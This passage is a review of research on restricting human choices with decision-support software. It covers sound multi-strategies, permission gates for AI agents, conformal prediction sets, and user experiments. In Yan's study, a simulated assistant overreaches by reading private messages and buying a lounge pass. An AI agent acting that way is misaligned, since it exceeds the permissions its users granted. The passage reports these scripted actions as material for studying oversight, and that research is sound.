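An error rate is misleading if the operator doesn't err at random. An operator who breaks the rule on the second stretch only when the road is icy adds 0.11 to the risk each time instead of 0.05, which lowers the tolerable rate from 0.65 to about 0.30 of all trips. If the records show only how often operators disobey, we can't tell this operator from one who disobeys only when the road is dry.

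### Advice for people who follow only some of it

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, assume that a person who ignores advice falls back on a known routine. With an adherence level h between 0 and 1, the strategy that the person actually follows is

h · (the advice) + (1 − h) · (the routine)

Low adherence is common in practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode 71 per cent of a forecasting tool's recommendations. The overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6 per cent, although they increased it for products whose sales were growing. They also cite warehouse workers at the retailer Alibaba who fitted orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended, because the software did not account for goods that fold or compress.

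Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that following good advice half the time can be worse than always or never following it. In one example, which they relate to a newly introduced treatment, the doctor's routine earns 0.50 and the full advice earns 0.55, but following the advice half the time earns only 0.275. A doctor who starts the new treatment as advised may return to their routine at the next step, which leads to a bad outcome because they have no experience with the treatment. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, changing the model can make the loss compared with the routine arbitrarily large.

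In this example, the best advice is to start the new treatment if the adherence level is above 0.9, and to keep to the routine otherwise. Finding the best advice is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP. If the model is right, this advice never does worse than the routine, since the software can always recommend the routine. The designer needs only a lower bound on adherence, because the advice that is best at level h is also best against an adversary who may choose any level from h upwards.

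Partial adherence can also help. If the unfamiliar state leads to a good outcome that the advice overlooks, a doctor who follows the advice half the time earns 0.775, more than she would by always following the advice or always following her routine. This can happen only when the advice is not optimal in the model and the routine happens to correct its flaw.

The same idea works for multi-strategies. One replaces each action's transition probabilities with h times the old ones plus 1 − h times those of the operator's routine, then computes a sound set as before. If the robot's operator routinely takes the short way and has an adherence of one half, both optimal sets have a worst case of 0.965 × 0.94, or about 0.907, and remain sound. The guarantee would fail if the operator overrode the robot's rule 71 per cent of the time, the rate among those merchants.

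Such a calculation can also rule out an action that is harmless for an obedient operator, because the action leads to a state where the operator's routine is dangerous. But the calculation requires knowing the routine. If the operator's lapses might take any form, the earlier equation for W_q is safer.

### When people write the rules themselves

Enforcement can also be sound for a rule that nobody derived from a requirement such as 0.90. A person simply writes down what the software may permit. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, presents a monitor of this kind for people and robots that work side by side. The monitor classifies each situation from the distance between them, the robot's speed, the force of contact and an emergency signal:

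| Risk level | Responses the rule permits |
|---|---|
| Safe | continue, slow down, protective stop, emergency stop |
| Warning | slow down, protective stop, emergency stop |
| Danger | protective stop, emergency stop |
| Emergency | emergency stop |

Rashid proved in Lean 4 that the monitor always picks the mildest permitted response. Lean 4 is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the proof applies to the program that runs, with no translation step that could introduce errors.

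The proofs are mathematically easy because they concern a table with sixteen entries. It is harder to choose the distance, speed and force limits and to ensure that sensors report the situation correctly. When speed and force are normal, the robot continues if the sensors detect no one, even if they have missed a person. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, prove a similar pair of results for a gate that decides which actions an AI agent may take in a company's systems. The gate checks each action against the user's role, the type of data, the budget, any human approval required and several other conditions. It admits every action that passes all the tests and stays below a risk ceiling, and no others. Because the gate tests each action separately, it can offer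 a most permissive set, like the one for a pure safety requirement. Tripathi and colleagues stress that the result is relative to the encoded rules and doesn't show that those rules are complete.

They also separate two ways in which the gate can let an unsafe action through:

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(the gate has the wrong facts) + Pr(unsafe action allowed, given the right facts)

The proofs cover only the second term. If someone has labelled a confidential invoice as public, even a perfect gate will let the agent read it. In the evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8 per cent of the events that violated the policy, and agents completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks.

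*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measures a gate's burden on its users as the probability that it changes an action that complied with the rule. This is a useful measure of needless interference, but it omits the harm caused by a bad rule. When enforcement forces the delivery robot onto the flooded road, the software is blocking an action that breaks the rule, so the resulting harm isn't counted.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested what happens when ordinary users write the rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and the other seven overreached, such as by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed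 some actions and referred the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Unnecessary actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about them | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 40.3% | 18.0 |
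| Automated review | 53.9% | 46.1% | 10.0 |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 66.8% | 10.9 |

The participants who chose their own rules were the least protected. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group, participants explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The software enforced the rules exactly, but an "ask" rule permits both approval and refusal, so enforcing it could not prevent a bad approval.

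The group with rules blocked fewer unnecessary actions even when the automatic refusals are included, so the result can't be due only to the "never" rules removing the actions people disliked most and leaving those they were more willing to approve. However, Yan assigned the later recruits only to this group, so the assignment wasn't fully random, and the difference from automated review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also had nothing real at stake, which may have made them readier to approve.

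Yan also tested software that sorts an agent's tools into such categories, though the experiment itself used fixed, checked categories. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each type of action, the software failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the missed tools to 11 per cent and raised the wrongly stopped ones to 7 per cent. These failures belong to the first term in Tripathi and colleagues' inequality, and proving that the gate applies its rules correctly would not prevent them.

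## Do people decide better with a restricted set of choices?

Soundness limits what an operator can lose by choosing badly, but only experiments can show how well people choose in practice. Experiments can test whether people do better with a restricted set of choices than without one. They can also test for complementarity, a higher standard that requires the person and machine together to do better than either does alone. An engineer who cares only about the measured result needs complementarity, since otherwise the person or the software alone would do at least as well.

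### People with and without a set

Milani Fard and Pineau tested their multi-strategies with a game because studies with doctors, which they would have preferred, are costly and hard to arrange. The player receives a target word, such as "marriage", and has ten clicks to reach as many Wikipedia pages containing it as possible. Clicking a word searches for it together with a keyword from the current page, and the game opens one of the top eight results at random. To model the game as an MDP, they sorted the pages into 20 topics and used the topics as states. Each of the 20 actions is a group of 20 keywords typical of one topic. They estimated the transition probabilities from 200,000 recorded moves.

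Some players had no help. For others, the game highlighted the words that belonged to a multi-strategy with a margin of 10 per cent, but they could still click any word. The computer also played alone, following the best single strategy and picking a word at random from the chosen group. The table gives the average number of pages found and time taken. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference this large between the two human groups if the hints had no effect.

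| Target word | Computer alone | People alone | People with hints | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 (103 s) | 2.63 (93 s) | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 (91 s) | 5.61 (84 s) | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 (85 s) | 4.39 (89 s) | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 (96 s) | 3.42 (85 s) | 0.46 |

For "marriage", "military" and "book", people with hints found 15 to 36 per cent more pages than people without them, and they also beat the computer. For "animal", where the computer played much worse than people did, the gain from hints was small and could easily be due to chance.

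The results are encouraging but not very firm. Milani Fard and Pineau tried seven target words and couldn't collect enough data for three. A standard correction for running four tests would leave the gains for "marriage" and "book" significant, but not the one for "military". Milani Fard and Pineau also chose the model's size so that the computer would play about as well as people. Complementarity is easiest when the two are evenly matched, because the pair doesn't have to outperform a member who is already much better than the other.

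Straitouri and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which people had to choose from the sets they were given. Each of the 1,600 participants played ten games on a map of a forest with 100 tiles, some of them on fire. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the other fires may then spread to neighbouring healthy tiles, more easily where there are more trees. A fire left alone lasts three turns. The final score is the number of tiles still healthy.

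An AI agent trained on 150,000 simulated games scores each burning tile. On every turn, the software rescales the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then adds a small random boost to every score but the best. It fades out the tiles that still fall short of the best by more than ε, the "level of human agency". Players can't select a faded tile.

With the best value of ε, people choosing from the restricted set earned an average reward 29.65 per cent higher than people who could pick any burning tile, and 2.31 per cent higher than the agent alone. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, with later ones counting slightly less. So if unaided people lost 50 tiles, the agent alone would lose about 36 and people with the restricted set about 35. This is complementarity, because people and the agent together did better than either alone, but the margin over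 the agent was small. Letting the agent play alone would have achieved about 94 per cent of the improvement over unaided people.

The main finding is that an intermediate value of ε did better than either end of the range. The two ends are in effect the agent alone and the person alone, so the best setting was already expected to do at least as well as both. Its advantage is somewhat overstated because it was tested on the same games used to choose it. But several other settings also beat the agent, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the advantage.

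### How much of the gain comes from having a choice

In the Wikipedia game, no group received hints from the best single strategy, so the results don't show that offering several actions caused the gain. Players may have benefited simply from seeing some useful words highlighted. Even a single action in that model is a group of 20 keywords, so hints from one action would often have left players several words to choose from.

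The wildfire game does allow this comparison. A player who may select only one tile per turn just carries out the agent's plan, so enforcing a single instruction would achieve the same result as the agent. The 2.31 per cent therefore measures the value of letting the player choose.

These players had no information about the forest that the agent lacked, so they probably did better by noticing when the agent's scores were wrong. A better-trained agent would leave them fewer errors to correct. An operator who can see ice on the road, or a doctor who has just talked to the patient, may have more to add than these players did, but the game can't measure how much.

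More evidence comes from prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers to a question with one right answer, such as what a photograph shows. Designers usually build them by conformal prediction. They run a classifier on examples with known answers, note the score it gives each right answer, and find a cut-off that, say, 95 per cent of these scores exceed. For a new photograph, the set contains every answer that scores above the cut-off. If the new photographs resemble the examples, about 95 per cent of the sets will contain the right answer.

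This guarantee, called coverage, is weaker than soundness because it doesn't protect users who choose badly from the set. These experiments can still show how ordinary people use a short list.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave people three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The two kinds of set contained the right answer equally often on the calibration examples, and participants could choose an answer outside them.

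People with conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people with three fixed answers or people without help. They also beat the model's own top answer on the photographs, but the model alone did better than they did on emotions and names. All three tasks therefore met the lower standard, but only the photographs showed complementarity. When the model was poor at recognising an object, such as a bandage or a bucket, people tended to recognise that object less accurately with the model's sets than on their own.

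*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compares a set with a single suggestion, a comparison missing from the Wikipedia game. On easy images, people who saw conformal sets were no more accurate than people who saw only the top prediction, and were sometimes less accurate. The sets, especially small ones, had some advantage on images unlike those the model was trained on. This fits the idea that offering a choice helps most where the model is least reliable.

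*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests one reason why results are mixed, arguing that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. A list of two answers looks the same whether the model assigns them equal probabilities or gives one a much higher probability. Multi-strategies have the same problem. The delivery robot's operator might see "slow" and "short" on the screen, but not that the short way adds 0.05 to the risk of failure. Without that figure, the operator can't easily judge whether a waiting customer justifies taking the short way. The display could show the risk beside each allowed action without changing the guarantee.

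### Where larger sets begin to hurt

Players got the best results in the wildfire game when ε was between about 0.08 and 0.12. At those values, a tile's score had to be within roughly a tenth of the gap between the agent's best and worst tiles, measured from the best. Beyond some point, more freedom made results worse, and the benefit disappeared entirely when players could choose any burning tile. Straitouri and colleagues don't report how many tiles the sets contained at the best values of ε, so the result doesn't give an ideal number of options.

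A rough calculation shows why a peak is likely. Suppose the agent's second-ranked tile is really better than its first on 20 per cent of turns, and picking it then saves two tiles. On other turns, picking it loses one. If a player picks it on 60 per cent of the turns when it is better and on 10 per cent of the others, allowing it saves on average

0.2 × 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.16 tiles per turn.

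Now suppose the tenth-ranked tile is better on only 2 per cent of turns, and picking it wrongly loses three tiles. If the player is just as good at judging it, the result is

0.02 × 0.6 × 2 − 0.98 × 0.1 × 3 = −0.27 tiles per turn.

Adding a tenth tile raises the count of allowed actions by one, just as adding a second does. A program that maximises this count would add both, as long as the set stayed sound. An optimally permissive set can therefore give worse average results than a smaller sound set. Soundness remains just as useful as an outer limit, but this is a reason not to allow every action within it.

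Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, found a similar pattern for single decisions. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, the researchers tested every set that the conformal method could produce with their classifier and calibration examples. As long as the set contained the right answer and the photograph wasn't too easy, both the more and the less accurate participants did better with smaller sets.

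Smaller sets can help for two reasons. Having more alternatives may in itself make a decision harder, an idea that psychologists and marketing researchers have studied as choice overload. Shortening a list also removes wrong answers, and if the right one stays, someone who guesses is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. The photograph experiment doesn't separate these effects. The difference matters for a sound multi-strategy because several of the allowed actions may be good, and removing a good option doesn't prevent a mistake.

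Cresswell and colleagues also compared set sizes. On the emotion task, a less refined method raised the average size from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1 to 56.9 per cent. For sets of any given size, people did about equally well with both methods. The difference was that the less refined method produced fewer sets with just one answer, and people did best with those sets, which left them no choice.

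### Finding the right size by trial

The best size depends on the people and the task, so Straitouri and colleagues search for it with a bandit algorithm, a method for finding the best of many options from noisy trials. The algorithm divides the range of ε into intervals, and people play games at the midpoint of each. It then discards the intervals with clearly worse results, splits each remaining interval in half and repeats with more games per interval.

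Judging an interval by its midpoint makes sense only if the reward changes gradually with ε. Without the random boost, a tile would enter the set abruptly at some value of ε, and the reward could jump. With the boost, the tile becomes gradually more likely to be in the set, and Straitouri and colleagues prove a limit on how quickly the average reward can change. This limit is very loose, about 1.6 million times the largest one-step reward per unit of ε with their settings, so they used 150 instead in their tests.

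This search ran afterwards, on results from the recorded games. One run used a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played. A hospital could not tune its sets of choices so freely, because each trial would be a patient's course of treatment and many trials would use settings that turn out to be poor.

One-off questions need fewer trials. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a person who finds the right answer in a large set would also find it in any smaller set that contains it. Each response then gives the result for about half of the settings still in question, so about seven responses cover all 120. This shortcut doesn't carry over directly to the wildfire game, where offering a different set on one turn changes which fires the player faces on the next.

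### Good averages from sets that are not sound

The wildfire sets have no worst-case guarantee, because the agent's scores assume that the agent itself will play the remaining turns. The software also measures each action against the worst one available, so its sets depend on irrelevant options.

The delivery robot has two actions on each stretch, so rescaling gives the slow way 1 and the short way 0. With ε at 0.1, the operator may only go slowly. If the operator could also drive into a ditch on either stretch, which always ends the trip, the ditch would score 0 and the short way would rise to 0.94/0.99, or about 0.95. The software would then allow the short way on both stretches, and the worst case would drop to 0.8836, below the required 0.90. Adding a terrible option would thus make the software allow a risky one it had ruled out. Since the short way scores the same on both stretches,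 no value of ε reliably produces either of the robot's optimal sets.

Yet these unsound sets could work well on average. An operator who takes the short way at random one time in five completes each stretch with probability 0.98, and the whole trip with probability about 0.96. If most operators behave like this, tuning on their results would not reveal that an operator who always takes the short way misses the requirement.

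Straitouri and colleagues report that in the wildfire experiment the whole distribution of rewards, not just the average, was better at the best setting than for people alone or the agent alone, so the improvement wasn't limited to players who were already doing well. But the players were trying to win, with double pay for the top tenth, so the experiment didn't test what happens when someone looks for the most damaging sequence of allowed tiles. Straitouri and colleagues write that high-stakes uses would need an extension that accounts for safety.

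The experiment therefore supports restricting people's choices but provides no evidence for or against soundness. A sound set can still rule out better choices, such as the short way on dry days, when it is safer. An engineer who wants both a guaranteed minimum and good average results could first compute a sound set and then test smaller sets inside it, which would all be sound too.

### Held to the set or free to leave it

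Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared two versions of an experiment. In the strict version, people could choose only from the restricted set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and give a different answer. People on their own were right 76 per cent of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8 per cent of the time. People were more accurate in the strict version than in the lenient one for every setting that performed reasonably well.

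This may seem odd, because a person held to a set that lacks the right answer is certain to be wrong. Let c be the share of sets that contain the right answer. On these sets, let H be the accuracy of people held to the set and F the accuracy of people free to leave it. On the remaining sets, let R be the share for which free people find the right answer elsewhere. The advantage of enforcement is then

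c · (H − F) − (1 − c) · R

Suppose 95 per cent of the sets contain the right answer, and people allowed to choose outside the set find it in 30 per cent of the remaining cases. Those cases then add 1.5 percentage points to overall accuracy. But overall accuracy falls if the same freedom lowers accuracy by more than about 1.6 points on the sets that contain the right answer, and only a few people choosing outside those sets would cause such a drop.

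Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result similarly. In the lenient version, people got fewer answers right when the set lacked the right answer than they got wrong when the set contained it. This is suggestive, but some of those errors must have been wrong choices from within the set, which enforcing the set would not have prevented. A better test would count only the errors people made by choosing an answer outside a set that contained the right one.

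Participants in the study by Cresswell and colleagues seem to have made sensible use of their freedom to choose outside the set. They knew how often the sets contained the right answer, and with conformal sets they chose from the set about that often. On the emotion task, both figures were 92 per cent. With three fixed answers, they chose from the set slightly more often than the stated coverage. But leaving the set improves accuracy only when the set lacks the right answer, and matching rates don't show that participants left it at those times.

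These experiments also weight all errors equally. Suppose enforcement in the example above raises accuracy on good sets by 3 points. Overall accuracy then gains about 2.9 points from those sets and loses the 1.5 points from rescued answers. If a missed rescue does more than about twice as much harm as an ordinary error, enforcement becomes the worse choice. The harm could be far greater than that for a robot facing a flooded road that its model leaves out. Results about photographs are therefore weak evidence for removing an operator's ability to override a machine.

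### Time, effort and satisfaction

The evidence that a shorter list saves time is mixed. In the Wikipedia game, players with hints were 7 to 11 seconds faster on three targets and 4 seconds slower on the fourth. Cresswell and colleagues found no consistent effect on speed. Conformal sets gave the shortest average times on two tasks, but the saving over no help was statistically reliable only for classifying names. On the emotion task, people without help were fastest. Reading a list and comparing its entries also takes time, which can cancel out the saving.

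Choosing among plans can also be tiring. In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) had 20 people cook soup with a computer-controlled partner. Participants took an average of 1 minute 33 seconds when they could choose among strategies and adapt to the partner, and 46 seconds when they followed a fixed plan. They also reported less mental effort and frustration with the fixed plan.

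The difference is large, but it is weak evidence about multi-strategies because participants who could choose also had to guess what their partner would do, which may have been the harder part. The reported counts also leave out four of the twenty participants. Of the other sixteen, six adapted to the partner, two of them successfully, and the ten who didn't adapt all succeeded.

Chen and colleagues studied people's opinions of multi-strategies with 100 participants recruited online. They first asked each participant in four ways how much they cared about a robot's distance, risk and number of packages collected, and turned the answers into a range of weights. For each of three maps, participants then compared a single route with a multi-strategy that showed several routes, both computed from their own preferences.

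Participants found the multi-strategy more informative than the single strategy in 71 per cent of answers, as one would expect from a drawing that shows more routes, and more satisfying in 56 per cent. When asked which they liked better, they were almost evenly divided. The published test result corresponds to 153 of 300 answers in favour of the multi-strategy (p = 0.729). Chen and colleagues conclude that people don't always favour multi-strategies over single strategies, which are simpler to understand.

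The 56 per cent is also less certain than its p-value of 0.038 suggests. The test treats the 300 answers as independent, although each person gave three, and one person's answers tend to be similar. Participants only looked at drawings and never steered the robot, met a blocked road or had any use for a second route, so the study can't show whether the extra routes would have helped them.

Respect for professional judgement was one of the original reasons for offering a set of choices, but none of these studies included professionals. The participants were members of the public paid to play a game, so they had no professional judgement to defend. Doctors might value the choice more, or they might resent the restrictions more because they are used to deciding for themselves.

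### The comparison that is still missing

A test of optimal permissiveness would have to compare sound sets of different sizes, and none of these experiments does. The Wikipedia game used sets with a worst-case guarantee in the model, but it used a single margin and offered the sets only as advice. The wildfire game varied the size of the sets and enforced them, but they had no guarantee. Chen and colleagues used sound sets but measured only opinions.

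Such an experiment could use the delivery robot example with four groups of operators. The first group would have to go slowly on both stretches. The second and third would each use one of the optimal sets, with a choice on the first stretch for the second group and on the second stretch for the third. The fourth would choose freely. The second stretch would be icy on half the days, and operators would see the ice but the software would not. Comparing the first group with the second and third would show whether permissiveness helps. Comparing the second and third would show whether the number of allowed actions is an incomplete measure, since both sets allow three actions but only the third group's set allows a choice where the operator has useful information. The experiment should also record the time saved.

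Such an experiment would have to be large. Operators who make perfect use of their knowledge of the ice complete about 98.5 per cent of trips, compared with 98 per cent for those who always go slowly. Each group would need about 11,000 trips to give the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The wildfire study cost £5,280 for 16,000 games, or 33 pence per game. At that price, four groups would cost about £14,500. That is affordable for a computer game, but a trial that needed a patient for each trip would be too expensive.
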